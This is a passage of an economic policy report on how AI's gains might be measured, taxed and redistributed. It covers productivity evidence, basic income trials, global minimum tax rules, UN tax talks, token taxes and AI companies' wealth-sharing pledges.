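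Economists disagree about what this evidence shows. Brynjolfsson says the United States is entering the "harvest phase" of the J-curve (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told 冯 that there had been no AI miracle and that total factor productivity was falling in 2026.

Furman's position is between the two. In July 2026 he estimated that AI had added perhaps half a percentage point in total to productivity since 2019, a period in which output per hour grew by about 14 percent. In November he called the signs of a gain "debatable and not large". By one estimate, output per hour is now 2.2 percent higher than an early-2020 forecast predicted. If his estimate is right, AI accounts for less than a quarter of that difference.

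A small positive effect seems most likely, but later revisions to the data could easily change the estimate. Mistaking a temporary rise for a lasting one could be expensive. The Congressional Budget Office, which forecasts the US government's finances, now assumes that AI will raise productivity. CSIS calculates that if the whole recent acceleration turned out to be temporary, the government would have to borrow about $2.2 trillion more over ten years.

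Faster productivity growth, whatever its cause, would not mean that workers were receiving the gains. In early 2026 labour's share of American output fell to its lowest recorded level, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search website.

European evidence is thinner. Between November 2025 and January 2026, researchers asked nearly 6,000 senior managers in Britain, Germany, the United States and Australia the same questions. About 69 percent of the businesses used AI, according to the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. But Fan and Nguyen note that most reported no measurable effect on productivity or employment so far.

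### Why poor countries are harder to measure

Statisticians in rich countries can use tax and payroll records, but in poor countries such records leave out most workers. A statistics office there may survey small traders once, then assume for years that their output grows with the population. Suppose it recorded $1 billion of output from market stalls in 2019 and has added 3 percent a year since. If AI helped stallholders raise their output by 10 percent in 2026, the office would still record 3 percent growth until it did another survey.

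An outdated benchmark can miss much larger changes. In 2014 Nigeria replaced a benchmark from 1990 with one from 2010, and its estimated GDP for 2013 rose by 89 percent because the old figures had given too little weight to industries that had grown since 1990, such as telecommunications. The official list of household purchases used to track prices can also be outdated. If it leaves out mobile data, a fall in mobile data prices won't show up as higher real incomes.

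Infrequent labour surveys make it hard to identify why incomes changed. A country that surveyed workers in 2019 and does so again in 2027 will learn how their incomes changed over eight years, but AI would be one small influence on that change among many, including the pandemic, food prices and the weather.

Wage data are missing altogether in many places. Of the 176 countries where Anthropic could identify Claude chats in February 2026, 117 had enough for Fan and Nguyen to study. Only 86 of those had their own wage and employment data. For most of the other 31, the researchers filled the gaps with data from a similar country. If AI raised teachers' pay in a country with borrowed wage data, those data would not show the increase.

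These errors are large compared with the gains economists expect. The IMF model described earlier predicts that AI will add 0.9 to 2.7 percent to the GDP of its "low-income" group over ten years, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3 percent a year. If farming makes up 30 percent of an economy and statisticians misjudge the harvest by 1 percent, their estimate of GDP will be off by 0.3 percent. That error could hide a year of gains from AI or create the appearance of gains that never happened.

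GDP figures therefore can't show that AI is already making low-income countries richer, or that it has brought them nothing. Data on AI use are flawed but more informative. If 1 percent of a country's workers used AI and it raised their incomes by 10 percent, total income would rise by only about 0.1 percent, assuming those workers had earned average incomes. So AI has probably not yet had a large direct effect on incomes in the poorest countries. This reasoning doesn't cover people who benefit without using AI, such as farmers who receive flood warnings produced with it.

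### The data that would help most

*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) lists public indicators for the United States of AI's capabilities and cost, its use by firms, and its effects on productivity and work. CSIS supports a Senate bill, the AI DATA Act, that would expand federal data collection and require a yearly report on AI's effect on the labour force. Most poor countries have no comparable set of indicators, and private companies own much of the useful information.

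The World Bank's own report relies partly on such information, including web-traffic data from Semrush and job advertisements from Lightcast (Nayyar, Siddharth and colleagues, 2026, *Reproducibility package for World Development Report 2026*). Other researchers have to buy these data or get permission to use them before they can fully check the results.

| Data | Who could collect them | What they would show |
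|---|---|---|
| Users and revenue in each country | AI companies | How many people use AI and how much the country spends on it |
| Card payments to foreign AI companies | Central banks and payment companies | Imports that business accounts miss |
| Questions about AI in household and labour surveys | National statistics offices, with donor funding | Whether users earn more, including informal workers |
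| Test scores, waiting times and patients' recovery | Education and health ministries | Benefits of free public services |
| New benchmarks for output and prices | National statistics offices, with IMF and World Bank help | Whether the economy is growing as fast as reported |

Household and labour surveys should probably come first, because they can reach a vegetable seller who doesn't appear in tax or payroll records. Interviewers could ask whether she uses AI, what she uses it for, and how her income and working hours have changed. Adding a few questions to an existing survey would cost far less than starting a new one, and interviewing the same people each year would let analysts separate changes in their lives from differences between people.

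Even then, people who choose to use AI may have been doing better anyway. Governments could avoid this problem by introducing a new tool in stages. For example, a farm ministry could offer an advice service in 50 districts picked by lottery, then in another 50 a year later. An ordinary household survey taken before the second group got the service could show whether farmers in the first group were earning more.

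## Could governments redistribute the gains made at home?

Governments in rich countries could redistribute much of the income AI generates there, but almost all plans for doing so are still proposals. Governments in low-income countries can redistribute far less, because they collect little tax and most AI profits are made abroad.

### Why revenue could shrink as need grows

Most tax systems rely on wages and consumer spending, and many tax profits at a lower rate than wages. In this hypothetical economy, the government taxes wages at 30 percent and capital income at 15 percent.

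| | Before AI | With AI, same output | With AI, 20% more output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 40 | 48 |
| Capital income | 40 | 60 | 72 |
| Tax revenue | 24 | 21 | 25.2 |
| Revenue as a share of output | 24% | 21% | 21% |

In the last column, the government collects 1.2 more in revenue than before, but that would replace only a tenth of the 12 that workers have lost.

Raising the tax on wages works only up to a point. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, calculate the most that such a tax could raise:

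maximum revenue as a share of output = s ÷ (1 + ε × s)

Here s is labour's share of income, and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when they keep less of their pay. If ε is 0.5, wage taxes can raise at most 46 percent of output when labour's share is 60 percent, but only 26 percent when it is 30 percent. All American taxes raise about 25 percent of GDP. Wage taxes alone could not match that if labour's share fell below about 29 percent, even at 87 percent, the tax rate that would raise the most revenue. Labour's share is still roughly twice that level, so this problem is distant unless AI takes over a great deal of work.

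### What could replace taxes on wages

Korinek and Lockwood recommend changing the mix of taxes as labour's share falls:

| Tax on | Today | If wages shrink but people still do the spending | If AI systems absorb most resources themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | Main source | Little use | Little use |
| Consumption | Supporting | Main source | Little use |
| Ordinary returns on capital | Supporting | Supporting | Main source |
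| Economic rent | Heavy, where officials can identify it | The same, and more valuable | The same |

They prefer consumption taxes to capital taxes because capital taxes discourage saving. Suppose someone can spend $100 now or invest it at 5 percent and have $265 in 20 years. A 40 percent tax on investment income cuts the return to 3 percent and leaves $181, about a third less. A consumption tax at a constant rate takes the same share whenever the person spends, so it gives no reason to save less. It also taxes existing wealth when people spend it.

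Whether a consumption tax leaves the poor worse off depends on what the government does with the money. The usual objection is that these taxes fall hardest on the poor, who spend most of what they earn. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) raises this objection but agrees that consumption taxes could work well during a transition. With a 20 percent tax, a family that spends $10,000 pays $2,000 and one that spends $100,000 pays $20,000. If the government divides the $22,000 equally, each family receives $11,000, and the poorer one ends up $9,000 better off.

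A consumption tax would have to be about 37.5 percent to replace every current American tax. At rates like that, people would try harder to evade it, for example by paying cash to sellers who don't report it. Korinek and Lockwood therefore see a case for also taxing ordinary returns on capital once a government can't raise the consumption tax any further.

In theory, rent is the best thing to tax. If a company would build a data centre for a profit of $20 and makes $60, the government could take most of the other $40 and the company would still build it. In practice, rent is hard to tell apart from a reward for risk. Suppose ten start-ups each invest $10 million, nine fail and one earns $120 million. A heavy tax on the winner's $110 million profit would make the ten a losing investment overall, unless the government also shared the losses of the other nine.

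In the last column of the table, AI systems reinvest nearly everything the economy produces, and people consume little of it. Taxes on consumption would then miss most of the economy's output. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing such an economy to harvesting a growing tree, since taking more now leaves less to take later. In their simplest model, the best tax is about 4 percent of AI capital a year, the rate at which people are usually thought to discount the future. Under another common assumption about people's preferences, it is 11 percent.

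Taxes on robots discourage useful investment. Sceptics cited in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also find them hard to define and administer. Korinek and Lockwood see one argument for such taxes, that they might push inventors towards tools that help workers instead of replacing them.

Redistribution works best in countries where the owners of AI live. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country like the United Kingdom that buys its AI from abroad. In the model, foreigners end up owning about 70 percent of the country's capital, and nearly all of it if AI rents grow with automation. A consumption tax would still apply to what residents buy, but a tax on resident owners would raise less and less.

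### Wage insurance and retraining

When workers lose a job and take a lower-paid one, wage insurance pays them part of the difference. If an accountant's pay fell from $60,000 to $40,000, a scheme that covered half the gap for two years would pay her $20,000 in total. Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework (2026) cites American research in which wage insurance paid for itself because people returned to work sooner, which reduced spending on unemployment benefits and raised income tax revenue. Studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

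The evidence on retraining is also mixed. Traditional government courses have had inconsistent results, while short programmes tied to particular employers have raised incomes significantly. Longer unemployment benefits helped American families keep buying essentials during the last two big recessions and did little to discourage them from looking for work.

These programmes helped people move to other existing jobs. If AI could do those jobs too, retraining would only send people into another shrinking occupation. Anthropic acknowledges this, although it has an interest in presenting the disruption from its own products as manageable.

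### Cash and basic income

A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. The largest long-running trial is in Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly began paying people in about 200 villages in 2018. In some villages each adult gets $22.50 a month for twelve years. In others, adults got the same monthly amount for two years, or roughly two years' worth at once.

Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, report on the first two years, when all three groups had received about $540 a person. Villages with a basic income had more businesses and higher profits, mostly outside farming. People did not work less overall, but they moved from wage jobs to self-employment. (Two of the researchers, Faye and Niehaus, are co-founders of GiveDirectly.)

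People who received a $500 lump sum opened more businesses and earned more from them than people who could count on twelve years of payments, according to OPB's *It's one of the biggest experiments in fighting global poverty* (2023). Two years of monthly payments had the smallest effect. One likely reason the lump sum did best is that $500 can buy a sewing machine or a stock of goods immediately, while someone receiving $22.50 a month has to save for it.

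GiveDirectly also reports good results from other Kenyan programmes. Blair (2025) writes on the charity's blog that one programme gave $1,000 each to 10,500 poor households and produced 2.5 times that amount in local economic growth without causing inflation. GiveDirectly says early results from a longer follow-up show recipients spending about 12 percent more than similar households.

The trials are good evidence that poor people don't stop working when they get free money. They are weaker evidence about a national basic income, because foreign donors funded the payments. Outside money can help a village grow without taking money from anyone nearby, but a government that taxed some Kenyans to pay others would reduce spending in one place while raising it in another. The payments of $22.50 a month also supplemented people's existing incomes, and would not be enough to live on for a call-centre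 agent who lost her job to AI.

Alaska has the best-known permanent cash payment in a rich country. The state invests part of its oil revenue in a fund and has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared Alaska with a weighted mix of similar states. They found that the dividend had no effect on overall employment, though the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. Residents who spent their dividends locally may have created jobs that made up for people who chose to work less.

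The Alaskan result can't show what people would do with an income large enough to live on, which supporters of a basic income usually want if AI replaces most work. Such an income would also cost far more. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of GDP.

### Public funds that hold shares

A government can also set up a fund that buys shares in companies that gain from AI and pays out the returns. Korinek and Lockwood favour starting such a fund early because it works as insurance. If AI stalls, the shares earn little, but wages and wage tax revenue stay steady. If AI takes over much of the work, wage tax revenue shrinks just as the shares become more valuable.

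How much the public gains depends on how the government gets the shares. Alaska's fund grew from oil on land the state owned. If a government buys AI shares at the market price, it gets the insurance but not at a discount, since the price already includes the profits investors expect. If it takes the shares without paying, the public gains at the expense of current owners, and future investors may worry that the government will do it again. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, argues against an AI fund partly because technology companies are very different from the industries that built the funds in Norway and Alaska.

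Even a huge fund would pay each person a modest amount. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the American public to own half of the big AI companies, a stake he values at $7 trillion. If a fund holding that stake paid out 4 percent a year, each of the roughly 340 million Americans would get about $820 a year, less than Alaskans usually receive from their state's oil fund.

### What is law and what is only proposed

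| Measure | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Investment accounts for American newborns | Law |
| American public stake in AI companies, with payments to households | Officials were exploring it in June |
| $7 trillion fund holding half of the big AI companies | Senate bill |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund and higher capital taxes | Company's suggestion to governments |
| Anthropic's wider investment accounts and wage insurance | Company's suggestion to governments |
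| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Company pledge |
| A SpaceX share for every American child | Elon Musk's pledge for 2027 |

The only law in the table, which was not designed for AI, gives $1,000 to each American child born from 2025 to 2028, to be invested in shares. At 5 percent a year, that would grow to about $2,400 by age 18. Anthropic wants to extend the accounts to adults in exposed occupations and allow them to be funded with shares in AI companies.

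*US officials explore an AI dividend for American households* (Chen, 2026) describes the administration's idea as highly unconventional. *The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us* (Hale, 2026) covers Sanders's plan for the 50 percent stake.

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, published in April 2026, suggests higher taxes on top earners' capital gains, on corporate income and perhaps on "automated labor", Fortune (2026) reports. It also proposes a public wealth fund that would distribute the proceeds of AI growth directly to citizens, according to The Decoder. The paper calls these ideas "early and exploratory".

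Anthropic ties its proposals to the unemployment rate. It would set up the accounts and wage insurance at about 5 percent and expand unemployment benefits at 10 percent. For unemployment higher than any on record, it lists options without choosing among them. The list, which Gizmodo quotes, includes a basic income and taxes on capital gains, consumption or the use of AI. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested paying for a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax. The company has also committed $200 million to research on such policies (Anthropic, *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund*, 2026), which is about one day's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

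Researchers in this debate often have links to companies. Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. Brookings discloses this on its web page for *Public finance in the age of AI* and says Anthropic had no input into the paper.

The pledges of shares came in October 2026 (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public*). Anthropic said it would put 5 percent of its shares into its fund. Those shares would be worth $75 billion to $100 billion at the valuation it was then seeking. Stockholders must approve the pledge, according to *You’re Going to Own a Piece of AI* (Diamandis, 2026). The fund is a limited liability company, not a charitable foundation, so the law does not require it to give anything away. Law professor Steven Dean told Marketplace that Anthropic could even take the money back (*Anthropic and Elon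 Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?*, 2026). Musk's gift would come to about $150 per child, or $10 billion in all, and could save him about $7 billion in tax if he made it through a charity.

A pledge is a poor substitute for a tax because the company can withdraw it. Still, $75 billion would help poor people a great deal if it reached them.

### What a low-income country could afford

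Suppose income in a low-income country averages $1,000 per person a year and the government collects 13 percent of it, or $130, in tax. If half the population are adults, paying each adult the $22.50 a month from the Kenyan trial would cost $135 a year per resident, which is more than the government collects for schools, clinics, roads and everything else.

Taxing the gains from AI would hardly help. Even in the high case of the IMF model, someone earning $1,000 a year would be earning only $27 a year more after ten years. A 13 percent tax on that gain would raise about $3.50 per person a year, enough to pay the basic income for nine days.

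Insurance for lost wages would miss most workers too. A woman who runs her own vegetable stall has no employer to confirm that she lost her job and no payslip to show what she used to earn. Anthropic, citing the ILO, notes that only 52 percent of the world's people have any kind of social protection. The ILO puts the share in low-income countries at about a tenth.

Korinek and Lockwood write mainly about rich countries, but some of their reasoning also applies to poorer ones. A consumption tax can reach informal workers when they buy from registered shops, even though an income tax can't. But if the rate is too high, customers will switch to stalls that charge no tax. Governments could respond by taxing things that are hard to sell informally, such as mobile data, but this would make AI more expensive for the people least able to afford it.

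Rent from land, minerals and radio frequencies is a better target. A mining company can't move a tantalum deposit abroad, and a phone company needs the government's permission to use the airwaves. Where officials can work out what these rights are worth and keep the money from disappearing, they could raise revenue without discouraging much useful activity.

### How Togo used phone data to find poor people

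With so little money, it matters a great deal who gets it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Togo wanted to send cash to its poorest people but had no national register of households' incomes. Its Novissi programme used machine learning instead:

1. Researchers surveyed a sample of people to find out how poor they were.
2. They matched the answers to those people's mobile phone records.
3. A program learned which patterns of phone use went with poverty.
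4. It then estimated the poverty of other subscribers, and the government sent money to the poorest by phone.

The main measure of a programme's accuracy is its exclusion error, the share of poor people it wrongly leaves out. Novissi's exclusion error was 4 to 21 percent lower than if the government had paid everyone in selected places, according to J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data*. But it was 9 to 35 percent higher than with a full register, which Togo did not have.

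These are relative figures, so the improvement is smaller than it may sound. If paying people based on where they lived would have missed 50 of every 100 poor people, the phone method would have missed between about 40 and 48. The phone method did not unfairly disadvantage women or any ethnic, religious or age group. But about 15 percent of households, probably poorer than average, had no mobile phone, and the programme would have missed them altogether.

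The method suits an emergency, when a rough answer now is better than a precise one a year later. J-PAL notes that older methods, such as asking a community who its poorest members are, may work better when there is more time. A permanent programme would also give people a reason to change how they use their phones to qualify for aid. Machine learning helped Togo direct its aid but did not provide the money.

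### Would faster adoption do more than transfers?

The World Bank emphasizes adopting AI and creating jobs more than sharing out the profits from AI. For low-income countries, the arithmetic supports this emphasis. In the earlier example of one rich and one poor country, AI raised the poor country's output by 0.75 percent, or by 1.9 percent if it adopted AI as widely as the rich one. If income is $1,000 a person, wider adoption adds about $11 a person. Taxing the smaller gain at 13 percent would give the government only about $1 a person to redistribute.

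Work also offers things that cash does not. Anthropic's framework calls financial support necessary but "not sufficient" because "there is dignity in work". No low-income country could support its young people on transfers alone if they could not find jobs.

But $11 is an average, and the early gains from adoption have gone mostly to firms and people who were already doing well. The AI adviser in Kenya made weaker businesses worse off. Faster adoption also may not create many jobs, since some of it would replace office workers. Transfers can reach people AI does not help, and are better tested, at least in Kenya.

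Cash and jobs are also less opposed than this argument implies, because Kenyan recipients used much of the money to start businesses. Some of it could speed up AI adoption, since a $500 transfer would easily pay for a smartphone.

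## Could gains be shared between countries?

AI's gains could be shared between countries, but very little money moves that way now. The largest profits arise in a few countries, no world body can tax them, and the United States opposes most attempts by other governments to tax them. Companies' voluntary pledges are small or mainly benefit people in their own countries. A modest cash payment to every adult in low-income countries would cost about $95 billion a year. AI chip makers earn that much in under two months, but it is more than half of all the aid governments gave in 2025.

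### Why the customer's country collects so little

*The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) traces the rules for taxing multinational companies to model treaties that the League of Nations produced in 1928. The rules divide the right to tax between the country where a company is resident and the country where it earns its income, called the source country. Under most treaties, the source country can tax a foreign company's business profit only if the company has a lasting presence there, such as an office or factory. An AI company can have a million customers in a country without such a presence, so that country may be unable to tax its profit.

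Suppose an AI company sells $100 million of subscriptions in such a country and makes a $20 million profit on them. The rates are only examples.

| Tax | What it applies to | Revenue for the customers' country |
|---|---|---|
| 30% profit tax, usual treaty rules | Profit of a company with a presence there | $0 |
| 30% profit tax, if the country could tax all profit from local sales | $20 million of profit | $6 million |
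| 3% digital services tax | $100 million of revenue | $3 million |
| 16% value added tax (VAT) | $100 million of sales, if no customer is a business | $16 million |

VAT raises the most revenue, and many countries already charge it on digital services from abroad. But customers usually bear most of it through higher prices, so it mainly moves money from a country's AI users to their own government. To get a share of gains made abroad, a country has to collect money that would otherwise go to the company's owners.

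Even the option in the second row would currently bring poor countries little from AI. Chip makers earn the biggest profits, and they sell mostly to data-centre owners and server makers in richer countries. A rule that gave taxing rights to the customer's country would therefore send most of the tax revenue to other rich countries.

### The minimum tax pays the countries where companies book profits

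In 2021 more than 135 countries agreed on a two-part tax reform through the OECD. Pillar One would have let the countries where customers live tax some of the largest multinationals' profits, but talks on it stalled. Pillar Two sets a minimum tax of 15 percent for multinationals with revenue above €750 million.

Suppose a company books $100 million of profit in a country that taxes it at 5 percent. Under the 15 percent global minimum tax, the company owes another $10 million, ignoring some allowances. The low-tax country can collect this through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates can. A country where the group only has customers gets none of the top-up tax.

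Some low-tax countries expect to gain revenue from the minimum tax. Ireland expects €5 billion from it next year and about €3 billion a year over the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) reports that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect windfalls. The minimum tax may still help poor countries indirectly, because a company saves less by moving profit out of them if it has to pay 15 percent elsewhere.

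President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in January 2025. A year later, the 147 countries and territories in the OECD's negotiating group adopted a compromise, according to the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*. Groups with American parent companies are now exempt from the two rules that let countries tax low-taxed profits earned elsewhere, but they still owe domestic top-up taxes, according to EY (2026). So Ireland can still collect from an American company's Irish subsidiary. But if the subsidiary is in a country without a domestic top-up tax, no other country can use the minimum tax to collect the difference.

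The OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* presents domestic top-up taxes as the main protection for developing countries. These taxes let a country that has given a multinational a tax holiday recover some of the revenue it gave up. But they raise nothing where the company reports no profit, which is usually the case in low-income countries whose people buy AI from abroad.

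### Digital services taxes and the threat of tariffs

Some governments have stopped waiting for an agreement and now tax digital companies' local revenue. More than a dozen countries have such taxes, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). The taxes typically apply only to the largest companies, such as Meta, Alphabet and Amazon. Many were designed for online advertising and marketplaces, so a government might have to rewrite its law to cover AI subscriptions.

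A tax on revenue is easier to collect than a tax on profit, because a company can move its profit to a subsidiary in another country but can't easily hide what its customers pay. It is also much cruder, because it ignores how profitable a company is. A 3 percent tax takes less than a twentieth of the profit of a company that keeps $67 of every $100 in revenue, as Nvidia does, and more than a third of the profit of one that keeps $8. A company that makes a loss owes the tax too. If every country had charged Anthropic 3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, it would have owed $510 million. Unless it had raised its prices, the tax would have nearly doubled its operating loss of $567 million.

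In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax on American companies. It is only a threat, but a small country has to take it seriously. A country that sells $600 million of clothes a year to the United States would be reckless to risk that trade for $3 million of tax. The calculation is different for the European Union, which has far more to collect and can retaliate.

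Talks on a common approach have restarted slowly and are still far from an agreement on who may tax what. The G7, a group of large rich economies, hopes to reach a "shared understanding of challenges" by the end of 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *G7 Expects OECD Progress Report on Digital Tax Talks by Year-End* (2026). Member countries have since asked the OECD for a plan to continue the work, Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* reports.

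### The United Nations tax talks

African governments, led by Nigeria, have tried to move the negotiations to the UN, where poorer countries have a majority. The UN talks would produce a framework treaty and two protocols, one of them on taxing services sold across borders, including digital ones. Negotiators are meeting in Nairobi until 10 December 2026. Three more sessions are due in 2027 before the texts go to the General Assembly that September.

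The main dispute is over Article 5, which concerns the fair division of taxing rights. Tax Justice Network Africa's *Updates from the Fifth Session of the historic Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee* (2026) describes the positions in August. The African countries wanted a country to be able to tax a company that has any one of several links to it, such as economic activity, revenue or users. The draft joined the links with "and", which could require all of them. Kenya also wanted the place where data are generated to count, not only the place where they are stored. This could matter a great deal for AI, since Kenyans generate data that companies keep on servers abroad.

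Germany said the framework should not create any new rules for dividing taxing rights. Britain objected that the draft gave too much to customers' countries and left its relationship with existing treaties unclear. Africa Confidential's *African negotiators claim ground in global tax battle* (2026) describes the August round as a procedural gain for the African side but not a breakthrough. A new draft released on 16 November leaves several of the most important questions open, according to the Center for Economic and Social Rights' *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi*.

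Eight countries voted against the terms of the negotiations: Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Nvidia and Anthropic are based in the United States, and SK hynix is based in South Korea. The United States has said it will reject the outcome, and a treaty binds only the countries that join it. However, many low-income countries have no tax treaty with the United States and can already pass laws taxing American companies. They lack protection against retaliation and a way to make a company pay if it has no local office or bank account.

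In August, Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* estimated that taxing multinationals where they do business would raise an extra $500 billion a year. In November, the group's *Biggest winners of UN move to make profit shifting obsolete oppose it* (2026) put the figure at $394 billion. Both estimates cover all multinationals, not just AI companies, and both come from a group that wants the treaty to succeed. The biggest winners in the second paper are the EU and Britain. Richer countries also lose the most to tax abuse now. By Bajpai's figures, lower-income countries lose $47 billion of the world's $480 billion, but that equals 49 percent of their public health budgets, against 9 percent in richer countries. Even a small share of the gains from reform could therefore matter to lower-income countries.

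### How a token tax would work

In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a token tax on AI use. Companies often bill AI use by the token, and the tax would add a percentage to that bill. At a rate of 10 percent, a company that bills a user $1 would owe the government 10 cents.

The tax would go to the country of the user who gets the bill. An AI company could run its model in a low-tax country and still owe tax in Argentina for its Argentine customers. A country with no data centres or AI companies could therefore collect the tax. A tax on computing power would instead favour countries that have data centres.

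The cloud company that runs the model would keep count and report what the AI company owes. It would try three methods in turn:

1. Check the AI company's token count against its own logs, without looking inside the model.
2. If that fails, charge a standard amount based on the average use of that type of model.
3. If that fails too, have auditors inspect how the model produces its output.

Irwin and colleagues admit nobody has solved the first two yet, so for now every audit would need the third, which companies would resist to protect their secrets. Some companies, such as Alphabet, also run their own data centres, so they would be auditing themselves. A simpler option is to tax what customers pay, as VAT does, instead of counting tokens.

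The proposal exempts AI that businesses buy to produce something else. Economists usually favour such exemptions, because a tax on inputs can push firms towards less efficient methods and raises their prices. But a company that replaces its call-centre staff with AI is buying an input, so it would pay no tax on it. Irwin and colleagues justify the tax partly as a way to stop tax systems from favouring machines over workers, and the exemption largely defeats that aim. It also leaves a large part of the AI industry's revenue untaxed.

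Taxing what consumers spend on AI would bring low-income countries almost nothing at today's level of use. Consumers worldwide spent an estimated $14.2 billion on AI in 2025, so a 10 percent tax would have raised about $1.4 billion. If low-income countries made 1 percent of that spending, which is more than their share of visits to AI websites in 2024, they would have collected $14 million, or 2 cents for each of their roughly 700 million people. Even if spending has grown tenfold since, they would collect only 20 cents per person. Poor people are the most likely to use free chatbots, and the tax would raise nothing from those.

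Irwin and colleagues discuss several other objections:

- Higher prices. If companies pass the tax on, a $20 subscription costs $22, and some people with little money will give it up. Speakers of languages that need more tokens would also pay more tax for the same answer, unless the rates allowed for it.
- Avoidance. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines receives no bill. The proposal would track advanced chips through an international registry, which would be intrusive and would miss small models on laptops.
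- Retaliation. The United States could respond as it has to digital services taxes. Irwin and colleagues suggest that a coalition of countries should act together, and point out that the EU passed its AI and privacy laws despite American opposition.

They also claim that revenue from a token tax would stay steady as models become more efficient, while revenue from a tax on computing would fall. That is true of a fixed charge per token, but they propose a tax set as a percentage of the price. If competition halves the price of 1,000 tokens, the tax on them halves too.

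A token tax is therefore more promising for a middle-income country with many paying users than for a poor one. In either case, the country's own people may end up paying much of the tax.

### What companies have promised

The best-known voluntary plan is the windfall clause, which O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues set out in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). An AI company would sign a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous by the standards of the whole world economy. One illustrative schedule works like income tax bands:

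| Slice of annual profit, as a share of world output | Share of that slice given away |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

World output is about $120 trillion, so the first band, in which companies give nothing, ends at $120 billion of profit. Nvidia's operating profit is about $310 billion a year at its latest quarterly rate. It would give 1 percent of the $190 billion above that level, or $1.9 billion. A company with a profit of $2.4 trillion would give about $251 billion, or about a tenth of it.

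The clause is insurance against an extreme outcome and would do little before then. Its supporters think companies may agree now because they don't expect to reach the higher bands, but would fight to keep the money once they had it. Making the promise hold would be difficult because the owners could move the profitable business to a new company that had signed nothing, or a rival without such a promise could attract investors more easily. Somebody would also have to decide who receives the money, and a California company might not choose people in low-income countries such as Chad.

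Actual pledges have been in company shares. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit foundation received a stake of about 26 percent, then worth roughly $130 billion. The foundation promised $25 billion for health research and protection against AI's risks. An early round of about $40 million in grants went to American community groups. Musk's pledge would send nothing to low-income countries. If Anthropic's promised fund of shares paid out 4 percent a year, all of it to those countries, each of their residents would get $4 to $6 a year, but the company has no obligation to do this.

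Free or cheap access gets AI to more people sooner. In November 2025, OpenAI began offering users in India a free year of its cheaper paid plan. The offer is also marketing, since some of those users will pay later. A company can end such an offer whenever it likes, and it doesn't help people without a phone.

### Funds for chips and skills

Governments and donors have announced several funds at international meetings since early 2025. None of them creates a legal duty to pay.

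| Announcement | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Current AI, a partnership launched at the Paris summit, February 2025 | $400 million at the start, with a goal of $2.5 billion over five years | Voluntary contributions |
| Africa AI Fund, Kigali summit, April 2025 | $60 billion | Target |
| United Arab Emirates, G20 summit in Johannesburg, November 2025 | $1 billion for AI projects in Africa | One government's pledge |
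| UN global fund for AI skills and computing | Up to $3 billion | Proposal by the UN secretary-general |
| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | No sum | Voluntary charter on wider access |

The two firm pledges total $1.4 billion over several years, though pledged money is not necessarily spent. Divided among everyone in low-income countries, it would be a single payment of $2 each. It could still be useful if spent on one shared problem, such as collecting text and speech in African languages.

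### What a cash transfer would cost

Suppose every adult in the low-income countries received $22.50 a month, the amount in the long-running Kenyan trial. With about 350 million adults:

350 million × $22.50 × 12 = $94.5 billion a year

In a country where income averages $1,000 a person, the $135 per resident would raise average income by 13.5 percent. That is five times the increase from AI after ten years in the high case of the IMF's model.

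| Yearly amount | $ billion | The transfer as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Government aid worldwide, 2025 | About 174 | 54% |
| Operating profit of Nvidia, SK hynix and TSMC, at their latest quarterly rate | About 670 | 14% |
| US data-centre spending above its earlier trend | About 400 | 24% |
| Anthropic's revenue, at its latest quarterly rate | 68 | 139% |
| Anthropic's operating profit, at the same rate | −2.3 | It has none to share |

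The last two rows show why a company's revenue is a poor guide to what it could share. Capital spending isn't spare money either, because companies invest it in the hope of future profit and some borrow it. The chip makers' profit is the most realistic source, though their home countries already tax it.

Payments would be hard to deliver as well as to fund. The low-income group includes Sudan, Yemen and North Korea, where a payment might never reach the people it was meant for. Many adults in the group's other countries have no phone or bank account. The cost would also recur every year.

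### Would rich countries agree?

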